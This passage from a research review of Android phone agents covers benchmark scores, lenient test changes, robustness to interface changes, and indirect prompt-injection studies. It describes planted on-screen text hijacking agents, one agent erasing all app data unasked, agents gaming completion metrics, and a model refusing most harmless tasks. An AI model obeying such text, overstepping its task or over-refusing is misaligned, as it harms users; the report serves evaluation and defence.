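Many developers publish recordings of their runs, which have let outsiders find errors. According to an August 2025 note on mobile-use, its developers had labelled some runs as successful although they contained incorrect actions, including runs of a task to create a note from the clipboard and a maze in the browser. AndroidWorld mostly checks the final state, so a run with an incorrect action may still have produced the right result. A note from the next day records that the developers had corrected the clipboard task. Some users also reported that the published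 code did not work.

Developers also change the test. Midscene reports that its agent scored 93.1% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, after changing how some tasks are prepared and the rules for passing others. Some changes fix obvious faults. For instance, Midscene waits for the expense app to create its database before loading the test data. Other changes make a check more lenient, such as accepting a recipe in which the agent left out the units of measurement.

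Midscene changed the passing rules for 11 tasks, and its agent passed nine of them in the first round, so the more lenient rules added at most nine passes. Without those nine, the score would have been 99 out of 116, or 85.3%. The true effect is probably smaller, because an agent that included the units, for example, would have passed under either set of rules. This calculation leaves out the changes to how the tasks were prepared, whose effect is harder to bound. It also leaves out Midscene's limit of 120 planning cycles, which is as high as AndroidWorld's step limit for its longest task. If that limit replaced the official ones, the agent had far more room for mistakes on short tasks.

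Scores can also be based on different numbers of attempts. "Pass@1" is the success rate on the first attempt, while "pass@3" counts a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeds. Midscene reports 93.1% on the first attempt, 95.7% within two and 97.4% within three. AGI-0 also scores 97.4% on the leaderboard, but with one attempt. Surfer 2, a screenshot-only agent from H Company, rises from 87.1% to 93.1% with three attempts. In real use, trying again cannot undo some mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

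### Scores from 2026

Many of the 2026 scores come from developers' model announcements, which are more recent than the leaderboard but often give less detail about the test.

| Model or agent | Published by | AndroidWorld score | Runs |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Midscene with Gemini 3.5 Flash | Midscene | 93.1% | First attempt, altered test |
| Holo4-27B | H Company | 85.1% | Average of two to four |
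| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen | 81.9% | Not given |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen | 81.0% | Not given |
| Holo3.1 35B-A3B | H Company | 79.3% | Not given |
| Holo4-35B-A3B | H Company | 77.6% | Average of two to four |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen | 70.3% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 62.0% | Not given |

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reports the year's highest score, 100%, for an agent refined over many rounds of the same task templates. Most models in this table are small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. A 27-billion-parameter model now outscores nearly every agent of mid-2025 on AndroidWorld, including those built on much larger models.

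Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published its four scores in August 2026. Its page describes the test conditions for many other benchmarks but not for AndroidWorld, so it is unknown what input the models received. The scores of Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.7-Plus differ by one task. Qwen3.8-27B's 11.6-point gain over Qwen3.6-27B is more substantial, and it also gained 20.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating desktop computers.

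Claude Opus 4.6 may be able to do better on a phone than its 62.0% score on AndroidWorld. AskUI's agent scored 94.8% and gbox.ai scored 86.2%, both using only screenshots and two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Opus 4.6 beat Qwen3.6-27B by 8.8 points on the desktop test in Qwen's table, but trailed it by 8.3 points on AndroidWorld. This reversal could be due to a poor fit between Opus 4.6 and the agent code, or to phone-specific training of the Qwen model.

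H Company reports that its 35B-A3B model improved from 67% with Holo3 to 79.3% with Holo3.1. The company had found that strong results in one setting did not necessarily carry over to another, and it names mobile devices and different agent code among the causes. Its Holo4 scores, from September 2026, are averages over several runs, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects published results. The Holo4 model of the same size scored 77.6%, about two tasks fewer than Holo3.1, which is too small a difference to show progress or decline.

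These announcements do not show whether the tree still helps. A developer could find out just by running the same model with and without the tree. H Company puts the cost of Holo4-27B at 8 cents per task in the figures LLM Reference collected, so an extra run of all 116 tasks would cost about nine dollars.

### Scores above the human baseline

Eight leaderboard entries score above the human baseline of 80.0%. Five use only screenshots and three are hybrid. AutoGLM-Mobile exceeded the baseline by less than one task. A score above 80.0% literally means that the agent completed more of AndroidWorld's tasks than the two engineers who set the human baseline.

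In May 2024, the best agent completed fewer than a third of AndroidWorld's tasks. The better agents now complete most of them, including tasks with dozens of steps. But an agent that scores 97.4% fails only three tasks, and if any of those have faulty checks, a more capable agent might not score any higher.

The average also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails, and an agent can score above the human average while lacking an ability that most people have. Stanford's AIMS Lab collected task-by-task results for three agents that scored 94.8%, 91.4% and 76.7%. All three failed a task that requires watching a video and writing down the text shown in each frame. Midscene's agent also failed it in its first round. A phone agent normally looks at the screen between actions, so it can miss frames while the model is working, and a tree does not normally contain the words inside a video. Neither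 input solves this as long as the agent sees only separate moments.

The score also does not carry over to harder tasks. Midscene (2026) tested its agent on the 117 MobileWorld tasks that need no external tools or questions to the user. The agent completed 92 of them (78.6%) using Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model than the one it used to score 93.1% on AndroidWorld. Its failure rate was about three times as high, at 21.4% compared with 6.9%. The agent's version and its limit on planning cycles also changed between the tests, so the difference does not reflect task difficulty alone.

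An agent's failure on someone's own phone can do harm that a benchmark failure doesn't, such as deleting a file or sending a message by mistake. If an agent has a 93.1% chance of completing each request, and its failures are independent, it has a 51% chance of failing at least one of ten requests.

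## Repeated runs and ordinary changes to the interface

An agent that saved a contact yesterday may fail today because the base model answered differently, the name was longer or the user had enlarged the display. Most published scores come from a single run on one phone setup, so they don't show this variation. Some researchers have measured it by repeating runs, changing the phone's settings or interrupting the agent. Their results also suggest which failures the accessibility tree might prevent, although most of these researchers tested only one type of input.

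### The same agent, run again

Rawles and colleagues ran the tree-only version of M3A, with GPT-4 Turbo, on three AndroidWorld seeds. It scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, an average of 29.0%. The 30.6% on the leaderboard comes from another single seed. The best and worst of the three scores differ by 6.9 points, or eight tasks, although the agent, the model and the apps were the same. A rough calculation shows what this means for comparisons between agents:

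```
standard deviation of the three scores:           3.7 points
difference between two single runs:               3.7 × √2 = 5.2 points
difference between two averages of three seeds:   5.2 ÷ √3 = 3.0 points
```

If two equally good agents each ran once on different seeds, a gap of about five points between their scores would not be surprising. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the variation, and the score of an agent that passes nearly every task has less room to vary. Testing both agents on the same seeds should make the comparison more reliable, because both face the same easy or hard details. More seeds don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 116 templates.

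With GPT-4 Turbo, the tree-only version of M3A scored 5.2 points higher than the version with marked screenshots, a gap of about this size. The version with marked screenshots scored 25.4%, less than a point below the tree-only version's lowest score on any seed.

To find out where the variation comes from, Rawles and colleagues chose five tasks and ran each 20 times, both with fixed details and with varied ones. The model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, was zero in their benchmark runs, yet the agent passed some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another with identical details. Varying the details had a larger effect. The agent never managed to add an expense or edit a note with fixed details but did both fairly often with varied ones, and both differences were statistically significant.

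One of these results arose because the expense app shows some categories only after a sideways scroll. The agent never discovered that the row of categories scrolled, so it failed whenever the task required a hidden one. The note task is also harder in some versions than in others, because the agent has to select and delete the existing text to replace it, but not to add a line.

Repeating a run with the same seed measures only part of the variation. An agent that fails twenty times in a row might seem unable to add expenses when it only can't find one category. Rawles and colleagues recommend reporting the average across seeds.

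M3A also ran on a Pixel 5 with Android 12 instead of the usual Pixel 6 with Android 13, and scored 28.4%, within the range of the three seeds. A single run can't rule out an effect of several points, but the change didn't stop the agent from working. M3A selects elements by number, so it doesn't have to give a button's position, which can differ between phones. The result is weaker evidence about agents that have to give coordinates.

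### Moved icons, other languages and larger displays

Lee, Min and colleagues (2024), in *B-MoCA*, changed more of the phone. Their live benchmark has 131 everyday tasks in apps such as Clock, Calculator and Wikipedia. It also has 45 phone setups that differ in icon positions, display size, wallpaper, language and device. They gave three models a text description of the screen and ran them on every task in three setups:

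| Base model, text only | Standard setup | Icons and sizes changed | Wallpaper and language changed too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 55.73% | 48.85% | 42.75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.69% | 31.30% | 25.45% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.90% | 19.34% | 16.79% |

These are averages of three runs. The agents could select elements by number from a current list, so moving a button should not have lowered their scores. Their scores still fell by 13 to 20 points between the first setup and the last.

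Lee and colleagues then tested a GPT-4o agent while changing one feature at a time, and found that moving the icons hurt performance the most. The standard setup has all the necessary apps on the home screen, while in the other setups the agent may have to look for them. When the Wikipedia icon was missing from the home screen, the agent tapped the Walmart icon instead. A tree gives the position of every icon it lists, but it doesn't show where to find an icon on another page. AndroidWorld's agents can open an app by name, so their scores don't reflect this kind of failure.

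Larger display settings hurt the agents' performance more than smaller ones, perhaps because less fits on the screen and the agent has to scroll more. They can also replace one kind of control with another. For example, the clock for setting an alarm was round in the standard setup and rectangular in the most heavily changed one. Changing the language to French did little harm, but the agents had trouble with Korean descriptions.

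On six of the harder tasks, Lee and colleagues also compared text alone with text plus a screenshot, using GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Text only | Text and screenshot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without worked examples | 41% | 33% |
| With worked examples | 49% | 39% |

The screenshot lowered the average both times, though six tasks are a small sample. Lee and colleagues suggest that the images were unlike the model's training data and made the prompt longer. Low resolution is at least as plausible an explanation, because the code had shrunk each screenshot to 256 by 512 pixels, which would make small text and icons hard to recognize. The averages cover only the test setups, so they don't show whether a screenshot makes an agent more or less sensitive to change.

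Lee and colleagues trained agents on human demonstrations and found that they did worse when the device setup changed, whether they read screenshots or a list of screen elements. A screenshot-only agent, which chose from a fixed grid of 378 positions, completed over 90% of attempts at one task in the setups it had trained on, but under 60% in new ones. A fine-tuned Llama 3 that read the element list failed to adapt to Korean or to a tablet.

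More varied training seemed to help. The screenshot-only agent's success rate at finding the "add a language" page rose from 23% to 53% when the number of training setups increased from 7 to 35. The number of demonstrations also rose, from 42 to 210, so the gain may have come partly from the extra data.

### Disturbances added to AndroidWorld

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, added 24 kinds of disturbance to AndroidWorld while keeping its tasks and success checks. They sort the disturbances by what they alter:

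| What changes | Kinds | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| What the agent sees | 8 | Larger or smaller text, smaller display scale, dark theme, landscape, half-loaded page |
| What happens next | 10 | Advertisement, permission request, update prompt, message notification |
| Whether an action takes effect | 6 | Delayed or dropped tap, frozen screen, app that needs restarting |

Each task has one disturbance, the same for every agent. Changes to the display last for the whole run, while a pop-up appears at a chosen step. The agents could take up to 20 times as many steps as a person needed, whereas AndroidWorld's usual limits are about twice the number a person needs. Even the undisturbed scores therefore can't be compared with those on the leaderboard.

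Liu and colleagues tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. All of them worked from the latest screenshot and a history of their actions. The six GUI-Owl models ran once on each task with the disturbance and once without:

| Agent | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Loss, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.79% | 48.28% | 15.51 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.66% | 41.81% | 22.85 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.71% | 26.29% | 22.42 |
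| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.10% | 29.74% | 13.36 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.90% | 37.07% | 19.83 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.67% | 43.10% | 24.57 |

Run-to-run variation is very unlikely to explain losses this large in every model. Larger models did not have smaller losses. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored highest without disturbances, but the much smaller GUI-Owl-7B scored highest with them, by six tasks.

Liu and colleagues report that the eight agents lost 13 to 36 points. The upper figure is less reliable than the table because it belongs to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose undisturbed score of 64.2% comes from its developers' paper, and they may have used a different step limit or setup. The other UI-TARS model's undisturbed score, 33.0%, comes from the same paper. Its results on the three groups of disturbances imply a loss of only about seven points, which is outside the reported range.

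The paper concludes that changes to what the agent sees do the most harm and failed actions do the least, but this order doesn't hold for every model. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B lost 25.0 points when the display changed, 12.5 when actions failed and 2.3 when something interrupted it. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost the most when interrupted (26.1 points), followed by failed actions (19.6) and display changes (13.6).

The mild settings for some disturbances may also explain why failed actions seemed less harmful. For example, each action had an 8% chance of being dropped, so about 43% of ten-action runs would contain no dropped actions (0.92¹⁰).

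Three disturbances lowered the success rate of all six GUI-Owl models. The average fell from 73.3% to 13.3% with a message notification, from 59.4% to 12.5% with a smaller display scale, and from 69.4% to 47.2% with a frozen screen. The percentages suggest that these averages come from only 5, 16 and 12 tasks, respectively. Results for the other individual disturbances were inconsistent. For example, dark theme sharply lowered GUI-Owl-1.5-32B's success rate but raised GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's.

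### Four ways of failing, and a way to recover

Liu and colleagues read through the failed runs and found four recurring patterns:

- **Repeating a missed tap.** After a change to the display, the agent taps where the button would normally be. Nothing useful happens, and it taps the same point again, in extreme cases dozens of times.
- **Not noticing that an action failed.** The agent continues with its plan as if the action had worked. In one run with smaller text, it typed a new contact's phone number into the company field and saved the contact.
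- **Following an interruption.** An agent that was supposed to delete three recipes pressed "Continue" on a security pop-up, then worked through several pages of security checks. It never opened the recipe app.
- **Losing track of the task.** An agent that was supposed to set the brightness to maximum dismissed a message notification, found itself on the home screen and declared the task complete.

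Repeating an action such as a tap helps if the phone did not register the first tap, but wastes a step if that tap was in the wrong place. The agent has to work out which happened, and the screen may look unchanged in both cases.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Test-Time Introspective Recovery, needs no retraining. Before each action, the same base model uses the current screenshot and recent history to check whether the agent is repeating something that doesn't work, whether the last action had its intended effect, whether something unrelated is covering the screen, and whether the screen still belongs to the task.

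If the model finds a problem, it enters a short recovery session with instructions for that problem only. The instructions are to close a pop-up without engaging with its content, or to try a different target or route after a repeated tap. The agent then returns to the original task.

Liu and colleagues tested this only with GUI-Owl-7B:

| Condition | Failed tasks without recovery | Failed tasks with recovery |
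|---|---:|---:|
| Disturbed | 60 of 116 | 50 of 116 |
| Undisturbed | 44 of 116 | 35 of 116 |

The method appears to help about equally with and without disturbances. Disturbances accounted for 16 extra failures before the change and 15 after it, so the agent improved overall but did not become noticeably less sensitive to disturbance. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the four weaknesses already affect agents on ordinary tasks. The gains of nine and ten tasks come from single runs and need repeating, and the method adds a model call before every action. M3A already uses a second call to check each action, so it might gain less.

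### Interruptions in other apps

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *D-GARA*, interrupted agents during 152 live tasks in eight commercial apps, including Amazon, Facebook and the Chinese maps app Amap. The interruptions included battery warnings, lost connections, crashes, permission requests and update prompts. They appeared when certain words were on the screen, and the agent's response affected what happened next. For example, Amap closed if the agent refused to share its location.

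All five agents scored lower with interruptions. The drop was smallest for GPT-4o, from 69.08% to 60.53%, and largest for AgentCPM-GUI, a small model trained to operate phones, from 59.87% to 26.97%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score both without interruptions (80.26%) and with them (68.42%).

Chen and colleagues also report the percentage of tasks an agent completed without an interruption that it also completed with one, which was 73.77% for Gemini. This measure is hard to interpret without repeated runs, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each task would score about 80% even if the interruptions had no effect.

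Agents often handled pop-ups by pressing "Close". When Chen and colleagues removed that option, leaving only a choice such as "Install Now", AgentCPM-GUI's score on this measure fell from 82.35% to 9.30% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 96.15% to 41.27%. So dismissing every pop-up, as Liu and colleagues' recovery method does, would not be enough in all apps.

Old information in the history can also mislead an agent after it has dealt with an interruption. When an app crashed, GPT-4o reopened it and returned to the search page, but pressed the search button without typing the search term again. Its history included the earlier step of entering the term, but the search bar now contained something else.

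*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on recorded screens from websites and Windows programs, not phones. Of its 5,318 tasks, 200 contain a problem such as a login page, an advertisement or a page that won't load. The correct response may be to wait or ask a person for help. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.61% of a sample of normal tasks and 4.73% of the tasks with problems. The general-purpose models completed almost no tasks of either kind.

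This comparison is weaker evidence of sensitivity than the phone tests, because the normal and abnormal tasks are different tasks. It also has the usual limits of recorded tests that accept only one path.

### Would the tree help when a button moves?

Repeated missed taps are the failure that the tree seems most likely to prevent. Suppose that an agent is filling in the contact form described earlier and has to change the phone type from "Mobile" to "Work". The user has enlarged the display by 20%, and in this simplified example everything moves and grows in proportion, except that the phone number field stops at the edge of the screen:

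| Element | Usual position | Position on the enlarged display |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number field | [160,980][920,1130] | [192,1176][1080,1356] |
| "Mobile" menu button | [160,1160][560,1310] | [192,1392][672,1572] |
| Centre of the menu button | (360, 1235) | (432, 1482) |

A screenshot-only agent that has learned the usual layout might tap (360, 1235). On the enlarged display, that point is inside the phone number field, so the tap opens the keyboard instead of the menu. If the agent repeats the tap, the field stays selected. A tree-only agent finds "Mobile" in the current list and answers with that item's number, and the code taps (432, 1482), so the model doesn't need to detect the change in layout.

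This works only if the tree is fresh, because an outdated tree would contain the old bounds and the agent would make the same mistake. The agent must also look up the number again, since the numbering can change when elements appear or disappear. If the larger layout pushes the button off the screen, both agents have to scroll. A screenshot-only agent with good grounding could also find the button in the new image.

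Liu and colleagues did not test any agents that use the tree, so its advantage in AndroidReality is only a hypothesis. Their results could also have a cause other than the model's expectations about layout. The smaller display setting reduces the screen's height in pixels to 94% of the original. If an agent's code still converted coordinates using the original height of 2,400 pixels, taps near the bottom would land about 140 pixels too low, even if the model had found the right button. That error would be easy to fix without a tree. Moved buttons also can't explain the losses with dark theme, because it leaves everything in place.

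Chen and colleagues provide a partial test, because they ran two models under interruption with different sources of coordinates. Both versions chose the action from a screenshot. In one, the code took the position from Android's XML file, and in the other the model had to estimate it:

| Model | Source of the position | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | XML file | 80.26% | 68.42% | 11.84 |
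| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Model | 45.33% | 41.33% | 4.00 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | XML file | 59.87% | 26.97% | 32.90 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | Model | 56.58% | 19.74% | 36.84 |

Positions from the XML file raised every score, Gemini's by far the most, but had no consistent effect on how much of their success rate the agents kept when interrupted. Gemini kept 85% with the file and 91% without it, while AgentCPM-GUI kept 45% with it and 35% without it. This makes sense if the hard part of handling an interruption is deciding what to do, since exact coordinates don't help an agent that has chosen the wrong button.

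The comparison doesn't test the example above, because neither version used the tree alone and the interruptions covered or replaced the screen instead of rearranging it. AndroidReality could test it, because its software can supply both the tree and the screenshot of the disturbed screen. Researchers could run T3A, M3A and a screenshot-only agent on the same enlarged and rotated screens, with the same base model and several seeds, and compare how much each agent's performance drops.

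## Misleading text on the screen

Much of the text a phone agent reads comes from people other than its user. Sellers write product listings, strangers send messages, and anyone can comment on a public post. The agent often has to read this text to do its task, but the base model receives it in the same prompt as the user's request and may follow instructions in it as if the user had written them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The text looks like an app's ordinary content, unlike the pop-ups and notifications that interrupted agents in earlier tests.

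Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking JARVIS*, tested agents with all three types of input against misleading text. Their benchmark, AgentHazard, assumes that whoever writes this text can change only what an ordinary seller or user could, such as a post, a review or a product description, and can't alter the app, Android or the request given to the agent.

### How AgentHazard works

The live part of AgentHazard has 58 tasks in eight of AndroidWorld's apps. While the agent works, AgentHazard replaces the text of chosen elements with planted text. It changes the screenshot and the accessibility tree together, so an agent that reads only one of them sees the same words as an agent that reads only the other. The planted text encourages the agent to tap something irrelevant, leave the current screen or stop. At the simplest level, the text is a bare instruction, and at the middle level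 it refers to the task. At the hardest level, people wrote text that closely suited the task or resembled a message from the app or the phone.

The recorded part uses 210 screens from 14 commercial apps, including YouTube and Spotify. Each of its 840 tasks requires a single action.

AgentHazard reports how much the success rate falls when the planted text is present. It also reports the misleading rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the text suggests instead of its task.

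Seven agents took the live test, but AppAgent was not among them.

### Results in live tasks

The table gives the live results at the hardest level, averaged over the three suggested actions. All agents except CogAgent used GPT-4o, and the last column shows their misleading rates with the smaller GPT-4o mini. CogAgent has its own model and could only be tested on taps.

| Agent | Input | Success without planted text | Fall in success, in points | Misleading rate | Misleading rate, GPT-4o mini |
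|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T3A | Tree-only | 45.8% | 26.8 | 22.2% | 25.7% |
| AutoDroid | Tree-only | 21.7% | 5.8 | 25.3% | 20.1% |
| UGround | Screenshot-only | 48.3% | 23.6 | 30.1% | 41.9% |
| Aria-UI | Screenshot-only | 38.3% | 12.6 | 33.4% | 47.3% |
| CogAgent | Screenshot-only | 17.5% | 1.7 | 20.0% | – |
| M3A | Hybrid | 45.8% | 19.6 | 34.1% | 47.4% |
| SeeAct | Hybrid | 18.3% | 3.4 | 17.0% | 19.5% |

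The two tree-only agents followed the planted text less often than UGround, Aria-UI and M3A, which use screenshots. SeeAct also uses screenshots, but it had the lowest misleading rate of all. It completed few tasks even without planted text, so it may often have failed before the text could affect it. That can't be the whole explanation, since AutoDroid completed nearly as few tasks and followed the text more often.

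M3A and T3A, the closest pair, had the same success rate without planted text. With it, M3A followed the text more often, but T3A's success rate fell more. This is possible because the misleading rate counts only cases where the agent takes the suggested action, and an agent can fail in other ways. For example, the planted text may hide a label that the agent needs, or the agent may react to it unexpectedly. In one run, Aria-UI had to delete a single recipe and read in the planted text that the task was infeasible. It then went to the phone's settings and erased all the app's data without asking the user. If the text was meant to make the agent stop, a strict count would record this run as a failure but not as misleading, although erasing the data did more harm than stopping would have.

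Most of the gap between M3A and T3A at this level came from text that told the agent to stop. M3A obeyed it in 56.3% of trials and T3A in 27.0%, while their rates for tapping and for leaving the screen each differed by no more than about six points. At the middle level, however, the gap was larger for those two actions. The results therefore don't show that screenshots make one particular kind of suggestion more persuasive.

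### Results on saved screens

The recorded test compares inputs across several base models, using step accuracy and the misleading rate.

| Base model | Input | Accuracy without planted text | Accuracy with planted text | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Tree-only | 62.45% | 40.38% | 29.17% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot-only | 72.62% | 41.58% | 42.29% |
| GPT-4o | Hybrid | 70.90% | 32.58% | 44.21% |
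| GPT-4o mini | Tree-only | 55.57% | 36.97% | 37.30% |
| GPT-4o mini | Screenshot-only | 68.21% | 29.56% | 52.62% |
| GPT-4o mini | Hybrid | 67.63% | 19.78% | 61.20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tree-only | 72.71% | 63.11% | 16.34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot-only | 73.10% | 59.67% | 21.75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hybrid | 82.32% | 64.09% | 23.17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Tree-only | 62.80% | 53.97% | 23.57% |
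| DeepSeek-R1 | Tree-only | 64.52% | 50.33% | 21.43% |

For every model tested with images, the misleading rate was lowest with the tree alone and highest with the hybrid input. For both GPT models, the gap between these two inputs is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's gap of 15.0 points is more than three times its standard error, even if only the 210 screens count as independent samples. Claude's gap of 6.8 points is less certain because it is less than twice its standard error by the same cautious calculation.

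The base model mattered at least as much as the input. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude lowered the misleading rate by 12.8 points for the tree-only agent and by about 21 points for the other two. Claude with the hybrid input even had a lower misleading rate than GPT-4o with the tree alone.

A higher misleading rate also doesn't always mean a less accurate agent. Claude was most accurate with the hybrid input even when the planted text was present, although its lead over the tree-only version was only one point. For GPT-4o, the better choice depends on how often planted text appears. If it appears on a share *q* of screens, the average accuracy is:

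```
tree-only:   62.45 − 22.07q
hybrid:      70.90 − 38.32q
equal when   q = 8.45 ÷ 16.25 = 0.52
```

The hybrid agent would therefore be more accurate overall unless more than about half of all screens contained planted text. But errors all count equally in an accuracy score, and following a stranger's instruction can do far more harm than missing a button. If 5% of screens contained planted text, the hybrid agent would follow it on about 2.2% of all screens and the tree-only agent on about 1.5%.

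### Whether the screenshot is responsible

Liu and colleagues conclude that adding vision makes agents easier to mislead. They suggest that models accept what they see in an image too readily, and that a hybrid agent treats the same words in its text input as confirmation.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the agents differ in more than their input. T3A receives only the tree, UGround only screenshots, and M3A both. But UGround also has a separate grounding model, and Dong and colleagues' prompt measurements suggest that T3A describes elements in more detail than M3A does. A long, detailed list might make a planted sentence less prominent, even if images had no effect.

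Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, kept the agent the same and changed only its input. TRAP uses copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and counts an attack as successful if the agent clicks a planted button or link. The input comparison used the copy of Google Calendar and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

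| Input | Runs | Agent clicked the planted link or button | Agent completed its task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree-only | 104 | 9 (8.7%) | 13 (12.5%) |
| Tree and screenshot | 105 | 11 (10.5%) | 9 (8.6%) |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The 1.8-point increase in clicks has a standard error of about four points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a six-point fall to a ten-point rise. That range includes a rise as large as Claude's in AgentHazard but not one as large as GPT-4o's. The agent also completed few tasks with either input, and a web page differs from a phone app. Korgul and colleagues report that other inputs, including screenshots alone, also made very little difference, but give no figures.

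TRAP is thus the cleaner comparison, though AgentHazard is larger. Even together, they don't show whether the screenshot itself or something else about the agents that use it raises the misleading rate. Running M3A on AgentHazard's saved screens with and without the screenshots, while keeping the element list the same, would answer this.

### Why a weak agent can look robust

A small drop in success rate does not show that an agent resists misleading text if the agent rarely succeeds anyway. With GPT-4o mini, T3A completed only 10.0% of AgentHazard's live tasks without planted text. At the hardest level, its success rate fell by just one percentage point, but it followed the planted text in 25.7% of trials.

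The misleading rate avoids this problem but has a related one, because an agent that gets lost early may never see the planted text. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents missed the text when an expert chose its location in advance. The small GUI-Owl-1.5-8B missed it in 22.9% of tasks, compared with 13.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If both agents followed the text 40% of the time when they saw it, their overall misleading rates would be 31% and 35%, and the weaker agent would look slightly safer.

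In TRAP, Llama 4 Maverick followed planted text in 17% of runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 20%, but Llama completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83% for Claude. Llama may have followed the text less often because it is less capable overall, so its lower figure is weak evidence that it is better at recognizing deception.

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem by testing agents on harmless tasks as well as risky ones. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, refused 67% of the risky everyday tasks but also 73% of the harmless ones, so its refusals of risky tasks are not good evidence of caution.

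MobileSafetyBench also has 50 tasks with planted instructions in messages and social media posts. GPT-4o resisted the instructions in 3 tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 15. To count as resisting, an agent had to refuse, ask the user for consent or declare the original task complete. An agent that got stuck would not qualify, so GPT-4o's 47 failures don't mean it was misled 94% of the time. The 50 tasks are variations on only ten scenarios. All the agents received both a screenshot and a text description of the screen, so the results don't show which input is safer. In both MobileSafetyBench and AgentHazard, Claude models of that period resisted better than GPT-4o.

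Training an agent to do its tasks better can make it easier to mislead. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AgentHazard's saved screens without any planted text. Its accuracy on ordinary screens rose from 32.34% to 49.52%, but its misleading rate also rose, from 27.86% to 46.43%. When they instead trained it on screens with planted text and the correct responses, it reached a similar accuracy (50.79%) with a misleading rate of 32.98%, still higher than before fine-tuning.

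Planted text sometimes raises the completion rate. In *DIBench*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026) asked agents working from screenshots to choose a listing in shopping, food and travel apps, such as the cheapest product. AppAgent, with Qwen2.5-VL as its base model, chose a listing in 42.0% of trials without planted text and in 72.4% with one type of planted text. Its rate of acceptable choices also rose, from 28.4% to 46.9%. But in 45.8% of trials, it chose the promoted listing with the text present and did not choose it in the matching trial without the text. The planted text led agents to search and filter less and choose sooner, so an evaluation based on completion alone would have recorded an improvement.

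### Tests with newer models

The closest repeat of AgentHazard's live test is *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which includes AppAgent. It uses 13 apps from AndroidWorld, but its threat is different: the app's own publisher plants the misleading content before release. Here the misleading rate is the share of tasks in which the agent taps a decoy control within five steps, in at least two of three runs. These are the live results on AndroidWorld's original tasks:

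| Agent | Input, as the study classifies it | GPT-4o | Qwen3.5-Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DroidBot-GPT | Tree-only | 40.4% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
| AutoDroid | Tree-only | 72.0% | 98.1% | 81.0% |
| T3A | Tree-only | 63.6% | 69.0% | 86.4% |
| AppAgent | Screenshot-only | 80.8% | 84.2% | Not reported |
| M3A | Hybrid | 90.9% | 75.0% | 80.6% |

The study classifies AppAgent as screenshot-only, although the original agent is a hybrid. Li and colleagues left out AppAgent's result with Gemma because that combination completed only 4.2% of tasks even without deception, so its misleading rate was uninformative.

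With GPT-4o, all three tree-only agents had lower rates than AppAgent and M3A, which matches AgentHazard's claim. This order didn't hold with the newer models. AutoDroid had the highest rate with Qwen3.5-Flash, and T3A had a higher rate than M3A with Gemma. The three tree-only agents also differed from one another by more than 30 points with every model, so the agent's design mattered a great deal even when the input type was the same. The planted content differed between input types, so this comparison of inputs is less direct than AgentHazard's.

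Li and colleagues ran AutoDroid with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at four reasoning settings, and its misleading rate on tasks the apps supported rose from 43.3% at the lowest setting to 79.1% at the highest. They suggest that a model that reasons longer may keep returning to the false information and treat it as evidence. Users are also unlikely to notice the planted text themselves. None of the 186 people who examined screenshots noticed it until the researchers told them where to look.

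Jin and colleagues adapted text from AgentHazard to different tasks and tested it on newer models. This reused text achieved the attacker's full goal in 10.6% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 40.9% with GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. Both models worked from screenshots, so the difference came from the models, not the type of input. Text that the researchers revised for each agent and task succeeded in 81.8% of trials with Gemini and 78.8% with GUI-Owl, so Gemini's low figure for the reused text doesn't mean that it can reliably recognize deception.
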